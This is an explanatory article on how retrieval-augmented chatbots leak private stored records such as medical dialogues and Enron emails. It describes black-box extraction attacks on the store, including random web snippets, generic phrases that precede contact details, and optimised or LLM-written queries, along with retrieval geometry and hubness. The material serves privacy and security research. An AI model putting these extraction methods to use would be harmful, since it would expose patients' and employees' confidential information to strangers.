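# How retrieval-augmented chatbots can leak private conversation records word for word

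## How a chatbot comes to hold other people's conversations

A chatbot built with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents, called the store, for text related to the user's question, then passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the reply. A store can hold anything from an encyclopedia to a hospital's correspondence. When it holds private conversations, one person's question can retrieve another person's conversation, and the model may repeat it almost word for word.

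Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, built a medical chatbot of this kind as an experiment, filled its store with past exchanges between patients and doctors, and queried it as an outsider would. One answer contained nearly all of a message from a patient to a doctor, including a first name, a diagnosis, the course of the illness over many years and the patient's current condition. The model had tidied the grammar and added a word missing from the name of the diagnosis, but otherwise stayed close to the original. The answer wrongly described the passage as context that the user had provided.

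### From question to answer

On its own, a language model can use only what it learned in training, which goes out of date and rarely covers an organisation's internal affairs. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to address this by connecting a model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Most later systems follow the same sequence of steps. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on RAG and privacy, divides this sequence into indexing, retrieval and generation.

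Indexing happens before any user arrives. The operator gathers documents, splits them into records and runs each record through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system stores each embedding in a database along with its text. The operator decides what counts as one record. Many operators cut long documents into chunks, but Zeng and colleagues stored every doctor-patient dialogue whole. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, offer both options in their test bench. The choice matters for privacy because the system retrieves whole records. If the search picks a dialogue stored whole, the model receives all of it, including the parts irrelevant to the question.

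When a query comes in, the system computes an embedding for it too. A component called the retriever compares this embedding with those of the records and returns the k closest records, where k is a number the operator sets. This is called top-k retrieval, and Zeng and colleagues mostly set k to 2.

Then the system joins the records to the query, usually with some standing instructions from the operator, and passes the lot to the language model. This combined text is the model's context. Zeng and colleagues write the whole process, leaving out the standing instructions, as

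a = M(R(q, D) ‖ q)

where q is the query, D the store, R(q, D) the set of records that the retriever returns, M the language model and a the answer. The double bar means that the system simply places one text after the other.

This formula has no term for the person asking, so two people who send the same query to the same store get the same records, even if one is the treating doctor and the other a stranger. The basic pipeline does not check who may read which records, so an operator who wants such a check has to add it.

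### Why operators store conversations

A chatbot that uses Wikipedia as its store poses little privacy risk, since anyone may read Wikipedia. The risk arises when operators add their own material. They have good reasons to do so, because they can update a store without retraining the model, and the information that makes a chatbot useful inside a company or clinic is often unavailable outside it.

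Real conversations are also attractive because they record how someone described a problem and what an expert said in return. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) noted in *ChatDoctor* that patients tend to describe their symptoms in casual, imprecise language, and doubted that invented dialogues would capture it. They used about 100,000 real exchanges to train an early medical chatbot, but for lookup the system searched Wikipedia and a database of diseases compiled from the health reference site MedlinePlus.

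*Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (Guan, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 articles on such systems. Most of the chatbots it describes search clinical guidelines, textbooks or similar sources. But one searches electronic medical records for clinicians, and the review lists health records and clinical notes among the most prominent kinds of data in the field. A medical chatbot that searches stored patient conversations is therefore plausible, though the review gives no reason to think this design is the usual one.

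*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes an archive of messages between patients and clinicians at a large academic hospital in the eastern United States. From 610,000 messages sent through the hospital's patient portal between January 2020 and September 2024, the researchers assembled 146,000 pairs of a patient's message and a clinician's reply, each with a summary of the patient's chart. They set aside 144,000 of these pairs to train models that draft replies. This, too, is training rather than retrieval, but an operator who already holds such an archive only needs to index it for a chatbot to retrieve from it.

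Medicine is one setting among several. Zeng and colleagues mention tools that complete emails, which would search a company's past correspondence. Qi and colleagues add the memory of AI assistants, which consists of users' earlier exchanges. Customer support logs are suited to the same use, since the solution to an old complaint may also resolve a new one.

Some conversations end up in a store without anyone deciding to put them there. Bodea and colleagues warn that staff put personal details into documents without realising that a RAG system will later index them. They also point to logs, cached answers and conversation histories, because if the system saves an answer that contains private information, a later query can retrieve it.

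### The attacker and the two conditions of a leak

Most of the research assumes an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) classifies attackers by how much of the system they can see and how much they already know about its data. A black-box attacker can send queries and read answers but cannot inspect the model's parameters or the embeddings. The weakest attacker in this scheme has black-box access and no prior knowledge of the store's contents. Zeng and colleagues also assume black-box access, and their attacker may send as many queries as the service accepts.

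The operator lets the public use the chatbot and lets the chatbot read the store. Together, these permissions give the public an unintended way to read the store, so this attacker does not need to break in. A leak can also happen without bad intent. Arzanipour and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a medical assistant about common side effects of radiation therapy and gets identifiable details from a patient's confidential file mixed in with the answer.

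An attacker may want a particular kind of information, such as phone numbers or cases of a certain disease (targeted extraction), or whatever the store contains (untargeted extraction). Both kinds of extraction differ from attempts to find out only whether a given record is in the store, and from attempts to make a model reproduce its training data, which don't require a store.

For a stored record to leak word for word, two things have to happen in the same exchange: the retriever must return the record, and the model must reproduce it. As a probability,

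P(leak) = P(retrieved) × P(reproduced, given that it was retrieved)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one query in ten retrieves a certain dialogue, and that the model copies out the dialogue in half of those cases. Then one query in twenty leaks it. The model cannot copy a record from its context unless the record is retrieved, and even then it may use the record only as background for a general answer.

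Zeng and colleagues argue that attacks on a RAG store differ from earlier attacks on language models because a single query has to influence both the search and the model. Extracting training data involves no retriever, and a chatbot's standing instructions are a fixed text that is always in the context, so neither attack has to steer a search. In an attack on a RAG store, wording that helps with the search can hinder the attacker's influence on the model, and vice versa.

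### Two public datasets that stand in for private ones

Researchers cannot reasonably publish experiments on a hospital's live correspondence, so they use substitutes, two of which recur across studies. Zeng and colleagues used both, and Qi and colleagues were still using them in 2026.

The first is HealthCareMagic, a collection of medical dialogues from the online consultation website of the same name. Li and colleagues gathered about 100,000 of them for their chatbot, reported that they had removed anything identifying the doctor or the patient, and published the collection. Larger collections exist because the website's pages could be copied automatically. *MedDialog* (2020) presents 257,454 English consultations from HealthCareMagic and a second site, dated 2008 to 2020 and covering 96 medical specialties. By its counts, each consultation has exactly one message from the patient and one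 from the doctor. Zeng and colleagues used a version with about 200,000 dialogues. Any cleaning of that version was incomplete, because the message in their published example still contained the patient's first name.

The other dataset consists of about 500,000 emails from Enron, the American energy company. The Library of Congress entry *Enron email dataset* (2015) explains that they come from some 150 people, mostly senior managers, and that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission posted them on the web while investigating the company. The curators later deleted some messages at employees' request. According to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*, the emails still contained personal information when the Commission released them on March 26, 2003, and one distributor has since withdrawn two of its versions for that reason.

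Both collections contain real people's words and some of their personal identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. Both were public long before anyone loaded them into a chatbot, so an experiment that extracts them reveals no secret. It measures how much a system with the same design would leak if its contents were private. Because the researchers have the full store, they can check each answer against it.

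One drawback of public data is that a model may have seen it in training. Zeng and colleagues note that the Enron emails were part of the training text of at least one model, GPT-Neo-1.3B. They score answers against the records that the retriever returned, so a match is less likely to be recall from training. Even so, a model might copy text more easily if that text was in its training data.

A larger limitation is that very few papers have exposed privacy risks or tested defences on RAG systems in actual use, according to Bodea and colleagues. Qi and colleagues point out that some papers use the full HealthCareMagic collection and others a sample. Papers also use different embedding models, language models and measures of success, so their counts are not directly comparable.

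### How researchers count a leak

Arzanipour and colleagues define verbatim leakage strictly, as the appearance of some piece of sensitive text from the store inside the answer. An experimenter applying this definition has to decide how long the piece must be, because any two English texts share short phrases and a three-word match proves nothing. Zeng and colleagues require a run of at least 20 tokens copied exactly. Tokens are the short words and parts of longer words that a language model reads and writes, and 20 of them come to roughly fifteen English words. Two strangers seldom write the same fifteen words in a row by chance, except in stock phrases and email headers.

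Exact matching misses answers like the one at the start of this section, in which the model corrected the patient's grammar as it went. For these Zeng and colleagues use ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between two texts. It rests on the longest sequence of words that the texts share in the same order, where other words may come in between. If that sequence has L words, and the two texts have m and n words, the usual balanced form of the score is

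ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

In an invented example, the record is "My left knee has hurt since Monday evening and I cannot sleep" (twelve words), and the chatbot answers "Your left knee has apparently hurt since last Monday evening and you cannot sleep" (fourteen words). The longest shared sequence is "left knee has hurt since Monday evening and cannot sleep", which is ten words, so the score is 20 / 26, or about 0.77. But the longest unbroken run they share is only three words, so a test for exact copying would find nothing. If the chatbot had instead replied "Rest the joint, and see a doctor if the pain lasts", the only shared word would be "and", and the score would be 2 / 23, or about 0.09.

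Zeng and colleagues count an answer as a close match when its score exceeds 0.5. This threshold is a convention, and the exact-copy test sometimes detects copying that scores below it. For example, if a model copies the first quarter of a long dialogue perfectly and then stops, everything in the answer comes from the record, but three quarters of the record is missing, so the balanced score is only 0.4. The same answer counts as a leak under the 20-token rule.

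For each measure, they report how many queries produced a match and how many distinct passages those matches yielded. Either number can be larger, because several queries may extract the same passage and one query may extract two.

Neither measure takes into account how sensitive the copied text is. Twenty tokens of email header count as much as twenty tokens about an illness, and a phone number is too short to count on its own. In their targeted experiments, Zeng and colleagues therefore separately count the information the attacker was after. For the emails, they count the personal identifiers that came out of the retrieved records. For the medical dialogues, they count a success only if the retrieved record names the disease in question and the model repeats part of that record.

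## How similarity search selects a private dialogue

A record can leak only if the retriever returns it. An embedding model turns the question and each record into lists of numbers, and the retriever compares these lists to find the records closest to the question. A stranger's question can therefore retrieve a patient's dialogue if the model places the two texts close together. Developers train these models to place questions close to the passages that answer them, and the models do this for confidential dialogues just as they do for public articles.

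### What an embedding model learns

The training data for a retrieval model consists of pairs, each with a query and a passage relevant to it. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, sets out a common training objective. For each query q, the developers supply the relevant passage p⁺ and a number of irrelevant ones. The model turns them all into embeddings, and a formula measures how well the relevant passage stands out:

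L = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(q, p) / τ) ]

Here sim is the similarity of two embeddings, the sum is over all candidate passages, including the relevant one, and τ is a small positive number that magnifies differences in similarity. L, called the loss, is close to zero when the query is much more similar to the relevant passage than to any other.

In an invented case with one relevant passage, one irrelevant passage and τ = 0.1, the loss is about 0.007 if the relevant passage has a similarity of 0.8 to the query and the irrelevant one has 0.3. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 5. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which moves the relevant passage closer to the query and the irrelevant one further away. Zeng and colleagues tested a small embedding model that was trained on about one billion pairs, according to Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*.

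The choice of irrelevant passages used in training affects how finely the model learns to distinguish between texts. The model learns little if a question about migraine is always contrasted with passages about football, so developers look for harder cases, such as a passage about a different kind of headache. A retriever that uses a model trained this way can pick out dialogues about one illness from a store full of medical dialogues.

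Similarity search can match texts that share no keywords. According to the documentation of Sentence Transformers, a software library for computing embeddings, it handles synonyms, abbreviations and misspellings. A visitor who types the name of a disease can therefore retrieve a dialogue in which the patient described the symptoms without naming the disease.

The system can also directly compare texts of different lengths, because a given model produces the same number of values for a question of eight words as for a dialogue of two hundred. The Sentence Transformers library distinguishes between symmetric and asymmetric search. In a symmetric search, the query and the entries are similar in length and content, as when someone looks for earlier questions like their own. In an asymmetric search, someone uses a short question to find a longer passage that answers it. The library's documentation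 recommends different models for the two, because a model trained for one may do poorly at the other.

### Measuring closeness

Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, gives typical embedding sizes of 384 to 3,072 numbers and writes out the usual ways to compare two of them. Cosine similarity measures how far two embeddings x and y, each with m numbers, point in the same direction:

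cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₘyₘ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₘ²) is the length of x. The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher means closer. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, extended to m dimensions:

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₘ − yₘ)²)

Here lower means closer. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, and then the two measures always give the same ranking. Multiplying out the squares in the distance gives

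d² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2(x₁y₁ + … + xₘyₘ)

With both lengths equal to 1, the first two terms add up to 2 and the bracket is the cosine, so

d² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

Zeng and colleagues used Euclidean distance, while Qi and colleagues filtered records by cosine similarity. For embeddings of length 1, the two measures differ only in scale. A Euclidean distance of 1, for example, corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5.

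In terms of distance, top-k retrieval returns

R(q, D) = the k records d in D with the smallest distance between e_q and e_d

where e_q and e_d are the embeddings of the query and the record.

As a small example, suppose an embedding has only three numbers, which stand for headaches, sleep and skin complaints. (The numbers in a real embedding rarely have such a readable meaning.) A visitor asks about headaches that disturb their sleep, and the query's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The store holds three dialogues. In A, a patient sleeps badly and has headaches. In B, an itching rash keeps a patient awake. C is only about a rash.

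| Record | Embedding | Cosine with the query | Distance from the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 1.13 |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 |

All four embeddings have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their matching components. For A and the question, it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. The retriever returns only A when k = 1 but adds B when k = 2, although B has only the lost sleep in common with the question.

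The score of 0.96 comes from six numbers, three for the query and three for the record. None of them represents the person asking, so the patient in dialogue A and a stranger would get the same result for the same query.

Sentence Transformers recommends comparing the query with every record for stores of up to about a million entries, which would cover both the HealthCareMagic dialogues and the Enron emails. For larger stores, many systems use an approximate index, which groups similar embeddings together and searches only some of the groups. Such an index returns results within milliseconds but sometimes misses a close record by chance.

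The language model plays no part in the basic search, and experiments support this. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran the same attacks against systems with different language models and measured retrieval coverage, the number of distinct records retrieved as a share of the most that the queries could have retrieved. On the Enron emails, the attack from Zeng and colleagues had a coverage of 87.4% with Gemini-3-flash, 87.0% with GPT-5.1 and 83.3% with o4-mini. The share of queries that made the model repeat a retrieved record varied far more, at 88.5%, 84.5% and 31.7% respectively. If an operator switches to a model that copies less, the retriever still passes almost as many private records to it.

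### Why dialogues match ordinary questions

A stored dialogue can resemble a patient's question in both subject and wording, because it contains a question from someone who had the same worry and described it in similar language. An encyclopedia article on the disease resembles the question only in subject. Zeng and colleagues computed one embedding for the patient's message and the doctor's reply together, so a new question can match the record in both of the ways that Sentence Transformers describes. The new question resembles the old one, and the old reply answers it.

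A private record can reach the model even when the system is working correctly, because the retriever selects dialogues only by their relevance.

Similarity search returns whole records, so a narrow question can retrieve a lot of unrelated material. If a visitor asks whether a certain blood pressure tablet can cause a dry cough, the closest record might be a long message in which a patient mentions the cough once, between an account of a miscarriage and worries about losing a job. One embedding represents the whole dialogue, so a single relevant sentence counts for less in a long record than in a short one. But the long record can still be retrieved if that sentence brings its embedding closer to the question's than those of other records.

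Sentences near the beginning of a document seem to affect its embedding more. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents or removed parts of them, and compared the embeddings before and after. Changes at the start reduced cosine similarity by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end.

*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) tested how this affects search. It grouped questions by where the answer appeared in a passage, then scored how high each retriever ranked the right passage, with 100 as a perfect score. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 85.2 when the answer began within the first 100 characters and 71.1 when it began after the first 500. Keyword search showed no such decline. The paper describes two embedding models, NV-embed-v2 and voyage-3-large, as fairly robust exceptions. On a second set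 of questions with longer passages, however, voyage-3-large's score fell from 92.7 for answers in the first third to 88.0 for answers in the last, a slightly larger drop than that of text-embedding-3-large.

Neither paper used medical dialogues. If their findings apply to them, the patient's message influences the match more than the doctor's reply does, because the patient's message comes first. A stored dialogue would then be represented more like a stored question, which would make it more similar to other people's questions.

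Some embedding models cut off long inputs. The default limit for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is 256 word pieces, according to Hugging Face. That is roughly 190 English words, so the embedding of a longer dialogue reflects only its opening. The database still stores the full text with that embedding, so a match on the first few sentences can return a diagnosis or a phone number that appears later and had no influence on the search.

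### How much the embedding model matters

Zeng and colleagues repeated their attacks with three embedding models, using Llama-2-7b-chat as the language model each time. Each run made 250 queries and retrieved two records per query, so it could retrieve at most 500 distinct records. The table gives the number of records retrieved and, after the slash, the number of distinct passages that the language model copied exactly.

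| Store and type of extraction | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | bge-large-en-v1.5 | e5-base-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical dialogues, untargeted | 434 / 138 | 331 / 118 | 478 / 188 |
| Medical dialogues, targeted | 465 / 120 | 445 / 135 | 446 / 139 |
| Emails, untargeted | 476 / 54 | 476 / 69 | 461 / 31 |
| Emails, targeted | 385 / 53 | 312 / 42 | 278 / 31 |

The largest difference in retrieval is in the first row, where e5-base-v2 retrieved 44% more dialogues than bge-large-en-v1.5. With bge-large-en-v1.5, different queries more often retrieved the same records. But no model was safest throughout. The e5 model exposed the most passages from the medical dialogues and the fewest from the emails. Its low count of copied passages from the emails is misleading, because the targeted attack with e5 yielded 140 personal identifiers, compared with 119 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 80 for bge-large-en-v1.5.

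Some of this variation is probably noise. The run that yielded 80 identifiers used the same embedding model and language model as a targeted attack on the emails in the paper's main results, which yielded 107. A gap of 27 between nominally identical set-ups makes it hard to rank the embedding models on single runs. Zeng and colleagues' broader conclusion, that leakage remained high with all three, doesn't depend on such a ranking. *ALDEN* (2026), which tested a different attack on medical data, also found similar leakage totals across embedding models.

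Two embedding models can expose similar numbers of records but differ greatly in whose records they expose. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compared the ten closest text chunks that different models returned for the same query, using Jaccard similarity. This measure divides the number of items that two lists share by the number that appear in at least one of them, so two lists of ten with four items in common would score 4/16, or 0.25. Most pairs of models scored low, though a few models, including bge-large-en-v1.5, returned results similar to each other's. The comparison used public collections of scientific claims and arguments. If the same pattern held in a store of patient dialogues, changing the embedding model would expose different patients without necessarily exposing fewer.

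Near-ties help explain why the lists differ so much. Lopez Fune looks at the gap between the best and second-best cosine for a query. In the three-record example the gap is 0.60, and no small change to the embeddings would put B ahead of A. A store with thousands of dialogues about the same illness may have gaps of a few thousandths, small enough for a different model or a different way of splitting the text to change the order. Lopez Fune shows that for independent random vectors of length m, cosines shrink towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/√m, so the gaps between ranks get smaller as embeddings get longer. The experiments use synthetic points rather than text, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it changes a real chatbot's results.

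### Queries that work on any retriever

A black-box attacker doesn't know which embedding model a chatbot uses. Qi and colleagues found that whether this protects the stored records depends on the kind of query. They used the Enron emails and paired three embedding models on the attacker's side with the same three on the retriever's side. From small to large, the models were all-MiniLM-L6-v2, GTE-base and BGE-large.

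One of the attacks, DGEA, selects the tokens of each query so that the embedding of the whole string falls in a region of the store that earlier queries have not reached. The resulting string isn't natural language, and where its embedding falls depends on which model computes it. DGEA retrieved many different records when the retriever used the same embedding model as the attacker, but it was much less effective when the models differed.

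The other two attacks in the comparison, IKEA and CopyBreak, use a language model to write their queries as ordinary sentences. They did about as well when the embedding models differed as when they matched. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the wording, because embedding models all place a natural sentence near texts with a related meaning, even though its exact position varies from model to model.

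Numerical optimisation has an advantage in coverage. Averaged over four datasets and without any defence, 60.9% of the records that DGEA retrieved were distinct, compared with 24.5% for IKEA and 26.5% for CopyBreak. An operator can weaken DGEA, the attack with the widest coverage, by keeping the embedding model secret, but this does little against plain questions from an attacker or from a patient who wants advice.

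### Whole records, chunks and triplets

How the operator divides the text also affects what the retriever can return. Qi and colleagues compared three formats on the HealthCareMagic and Enron data. In the first, each dialogue or email is one record. For the second, they joined the texts and cut them into fixed-length chunks, each overlapping its neighbour by 20%. For the third, they extracted relation triplets, which are short statements that link two things, such as "patient – takes – insulin".

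Counting leaked records would not be a fair comparison, since one dialogue may contain as much information as a dozen triplets. Qi and colleagues instead listed the key pieces of private information in the data and calculated

leakage per token = distinct private items retrieved / total tokens retrieved

By this measure, chunks leaked least under every attack and triplets leaked substantially more than whole records. The difference comes from how much other text surrounds the private details. A chunk may start or stop in the middle of a patient's story, and the overlap between chunks makes the retriever return some sentences twice, which adds tokens but no new information. A triplet has hardly any surrounding text because the extraction step has already removed the greetings and small talk and kept the facts, many of which are private.

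A search can retrieve more private facts per token but fewer in total, as another invented example shows. Suppose a dialogue of 200 tokens contains four private facts and a triplet of 10 tokens contains one. A search that returns two dialogues retrieves eight facts in 400 tokens, or 0.02 per token. A search that returns two triplets retrieves two facts in 20 tokens, or 0.1 per token. Triplets look five times worse per token, even though the visitor's query retrieves a quarter as many facts. Which figure matters more depends on how many triplets the system returns for each query.

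The measure also covers only retrieval, not whether the model repeats what was retrieved. The storage format also affects how much text can leak word for word. A store of whole records can return a patient's entire message, and a store of chunks can return a continuous stretch of it. If the operator keeps only the triplets, the store no longer contains the patient's own sentences, but it may still contain the diagnosis and the name.

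## Why generic phrases also bring up private records

A query can retrieve a private record that is unrelated to it. Zeng and colleagues showed this with snippets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They drew 250 snippets at random, each at most 15 tokens long, added a fixed instruction for the language model, and again had the retriever return two records per query. The queries retrieved 331 distinct medical dialogues and 452 distinct Enron emails, out of a possible 500 records from each store.

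These snippets brought up private records mainly because the retriever has no minimum standard for a match, so it returns records even when they match poorly. The snippets weren't aimed at any patient or employee, and the models had no hidden trigger planted beforehand. Which records come up also depends on two other effects. Some stock phrases lie close to the personal details they usually introduce, and some records lie close to an unusually wide range of queries.

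### Top-k retrieval always returns something

Under top-k retrieval, a record only has to be closer to the query than its competitors are, however far away they all lie.

The three dialogues from the earlier example show the effect. Their embeddings were (0.6, 0.8, 0) for A, (0, 0.6, 0.8) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. Suppose that a visitor sends an unrelated query with the embedding (0.28, 0, −0.96). Its cosines with the three records are

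A: 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.17

B: −0.96 × 0.8 = −0.77

C: −0.96 × 1 = −0.96

A cosine of 0.17 is a poor match compared with the 0.96 between A and the question about headaches. But it is the highest of the three, so the retriever returns A. With k = 2, it also returns B, even though B's embedding points largely in the opposite direction from the query's.

With a similarity threshold, such as a minimum cosine of 0.5, the unrelated query would retrieve nothing and the headache question would still retrieve A. The basic pipeline has no threshold. Operators can add one, but it would make the chatbot somewhat less useful to ordinary users.

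Ordinary visitors, like attackers, send unrelated text. In a pipeline that searches at every message, a visitor who types "thank you" triggers a search, and the model writes its reply with two patients' dialogues in its context.

Zeng and colleagues also ran tests that limited how far a retrieved record could be from the query. The results show how far away the records retrieved without a limit had been. The table gives the number of distinct records retrieved with no limit and with three limits. These were separate runs, so the totals differ from those above.

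| Store and type of query | No limit | Within 0.8 | Within 0.6 | Within 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical dialogues, questions naming a disease | 236 | 236 | 236 | 127 |
| Medical dialogues, random web text | 178 | 98 | 8 | 0 |
| Emails, everyday phrases | 352 | 248 | 41 | 0 |
| Emails, random web text | 478 | 275 | 23 | 0 |

For embeddings of length 1, a distance of 0.6 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.82. Every dialogue retrieved with the disease questions was within that distance, compared with fewer than 5% of those retrieved with random text. The retriever had no distance limit, so it passed all of them to the model.

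Qi and colleagues saw the same thing on the HealthCareMagic dialogues. Their least relevant queries retrieved records with cosines of around 0.2, while queries in ordinary, on-topic sentences retrieved records at around 0.4. (Embedding models differ in the scores they give to unrelated texts, so these figures are only comparable within one experiment.)

### Why random words reach fewer records than real sentences

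The missing floor guarantees that each query gets a result, but the result may be one that an earlier query already retrieved. Qi and colleagues measure this with a score they call retriever extraction effectiveness:

effectiveness = distinct target records retrieved / all records returned, counting repeats

In untargeted extraction, every record in the store is a target. If 100 queries return two records each, and those 200 results contain only 40 different records, the effectiveness is 40/200, or 20%.

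Their benchmark includes three kinds of query that make no use of earlier answers. Without any defence, and averaged over four stores, their effectiveness was as follows:

| Type of query | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Random sentences written by a language model | 11.7% |
| Random tokens strung together | 20.3% |
| Queries matched to the embeddings of encyclopedia sentences | 56.9% |

Only two of the four stores, HealthCareMagic and Enron, stand in for private data. The others contain material about Harry Potter and Pokémon.

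According to Qi and colleagues, strings of random tokens fit poorly into the arrangement that an embedding model has learned for real sentences, so they tend to retrieve the same records again and again. The model learns from natural language, and these strings resemble nothing in its training data. Random queries therefore scatter poorly across a store, even though the tokens can form an almost unlimited number of strings. One way to picture this is that many embedding models average over the tokens of a text, and a random string has no subject, such as headaches or skin complaints, to pull its average in a particular direction. The averages of many random strings come out much alike, just as the average of fifty dice rolls is nearly always close to 3.5.

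The random sentences did worse still, although they were fluent. A language model wrote them all from the same request, and its answers covered a narrow range even at a setting that makes word choice more random. The encyclopedia sentences were about many subjects, so queries matched to them reached many parts of the store.

The web snippets in the earlier experiment fit this pattern. By the same formula, their effectiveness was 331/500, or 66%, on the medical dialogues and 452/500, or 90%, on the emails. Both figures are far above the 11.7% for the benchmark's random sentences, probably because the snippets came from many writers on many subjects. Store size also plays a part, since repeats start early in the Pokémon store, which has only about 1,300 records, while Zeng and colleagues searched hundreds of thousands.

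The 66% figure understates the range of records the snippets alone would have retrieved, because every query also carried the same instruction to the language model, and shared wording makes embeddings more alike. When Zeng and colleagues varied this instruction, the queries retrieved 442 distinct dialogues without one but only 266 with a long one, because the fixed text made up much of each query. For emails, the number fell less, from 482 to 439. Without an instruction, though, the model repeated far less of the retrieved text.

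### Phrases that usually come before personal details

Some everyday phrases are good for finding personal details even though they aren't about any particular subject. People tend to introduce a phone number or email address in a few standard ways, such as "please call me at". A query made up of such a phrase resembles the records that contain one. If the query matches a record, the system returns the whole record, including the phone number or email address.

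In the targeted tests on the Enron emails, Zeng and colleagues sent 250 variations on generic phrases, none of which had to identify a person or a subject. These messages retrieved 322 distinct emails, and one of the language models repeated 256 personal identifiers from them.

A two-line message that asks a colleague to call and gives a home number is probably more exposed to this kind of query than a long contract discussion that ends with the same request, because each sentence counts for more in a short record. The experiment did not break down its results by record length.

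The phrases retrieved fewer distinct emails than the random snippets. When the retriever returned a single record per query, 250 phrases retrieved 167 distinct emails and 250 snippets retrieved 239. This is expected because the phrases all mean nearly the same thing, so they retrieve from the same small part of the store.

The evidence that these phrases outperform random text is weaker than it looks. In the distance table, the phrases were closer than random text to the emails they retrieved, but not by much. For the phrases, 12% of retrieved emails were within a distance of 0.6 and 70% were within 0.8, compared with 5% and 58% for random text. Zeng and colleagues also did not report how many identifiers the random text retrieved. It probably retrieved some, because business emails often have contact details in their headers and signatures. The tests show that a phrase with no name in it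 can retrieve strangers' phone numbers, but they don't show how much the choice of phrase adds.

### Records that are close to many queries

A few records may come up for many queries that have little in common. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) traced this effect, which they call hubness, to the geometry of high-dimensional data. Researchers in music retrieval, speech recognition and fingerprint identification had already observed it but offered little explanation.

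The definition counts how often a point appears in other points' lists of neighbours:

Nₖ(x) = the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours

Each point has exactly k nearest neighbours, so Nₖ, the number of neighbour lists a point appears in, always averages k. A hub is a point whose Nₖ is far above that average, and an antihub appears in very few lists or none. For a chatbot, the natural equivalent of Nₖ is the number of queries that have a given record among their top k results.

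Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points and counted how often each appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others (k = 5). They measured the skewness of these counts, which is zero when the distribution is symmetrical and grows when a few counts lie far above the rest. For points spread evenly over a cube, with Euclidean distance, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. They also examined 50 real data sets, including some text, and found that the counts in most were skewed in the same direction. Skewness tended to be higher in data sets with more dimensions (a correlation of 0.62), though the effect was weaker than in the artificial data.

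Hubs arise because some points lie near the centre of the data. If c is the average of all query embeddings and x is a record, then

average of ‖q − x‖² over all queries q = ‖x − c‖² + V

where V measures how widely the queries spread around c. V is the same for every record, so a record near the centre is, on average, closer to the queries than a record at the edge. In three dimensions this advantage hardly matters, since a query in a large data set nearly always has some record right beside it. In hundreds of dimensions the distances are all much alike, and a small advantage can decide the ranking.

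This effect also depends on the retriever having no minimum similarity for a match. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubness does not occur when a search uses a fixed distance limit instead of the k nearest neighbours. Without a limit, the retriever returns the nearest record even if it is far from the query, and that record is often one near the centre of the data.

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) shows mathematically that hubs of this kind persist under cosine distance. According to the paper, texts on different topics form separate clusters, so the centre of the whole collection may lie outside all of them, which weakens the effect. The conditions for hubs are easier to meet within a single small cluster.

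In *HypRAG*, Madhu, Bui and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in text retrieval by running 6,980 queries against 100,000 web passages, with k = 10. With a conventional embedding model, 74.3% of the passages never appeared in any result. About half would have been left out even if each of the 69,800 result places had gone to a passage drawn at random. The other two models left out 61.6% and 97.5%, so the choice of model matters a great deal. In a separate case study on a television manual, Madhu and colleagues found that one retriever returned the same generic passages whatever the question.

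Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, used bge-large-en-v1.5, the embedding model that Zeng and colleagues mainly relied on. Their collection held 100,000 documents, mostly on finance and biomedicine. They defined natural hubs as the 1% of documents that queries retrieved most often, then counted how many of 5,571 test queries had each hub in their top ten results. The median hub appeared for only about 0.11% of the queries, or roughly six, compared with 0.01% for an average document.

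Pathak and Sharma found that definitions and overviews, though more general, behaved no more like hubs than randomly chosen documents from the same collection. An operator could not reliably identify the hubs in a store by reading the records.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes much more common hubs, which appear for 20% to 50% of queries or more. But the paper is about records that an attacker has planted, which requires write access to the store. A black-box attacker lacks that access and can only benefit from natural hubs.

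No published study appears to have measured hubness in a store of private dialogues, so its role in these leaks is an inference. There is reason to expect hubs there, since such a store uses the same embedding models and top-k rule. A store that holds only medical dialogues may also behave more like a single topic cluster than a collection of web pages does.

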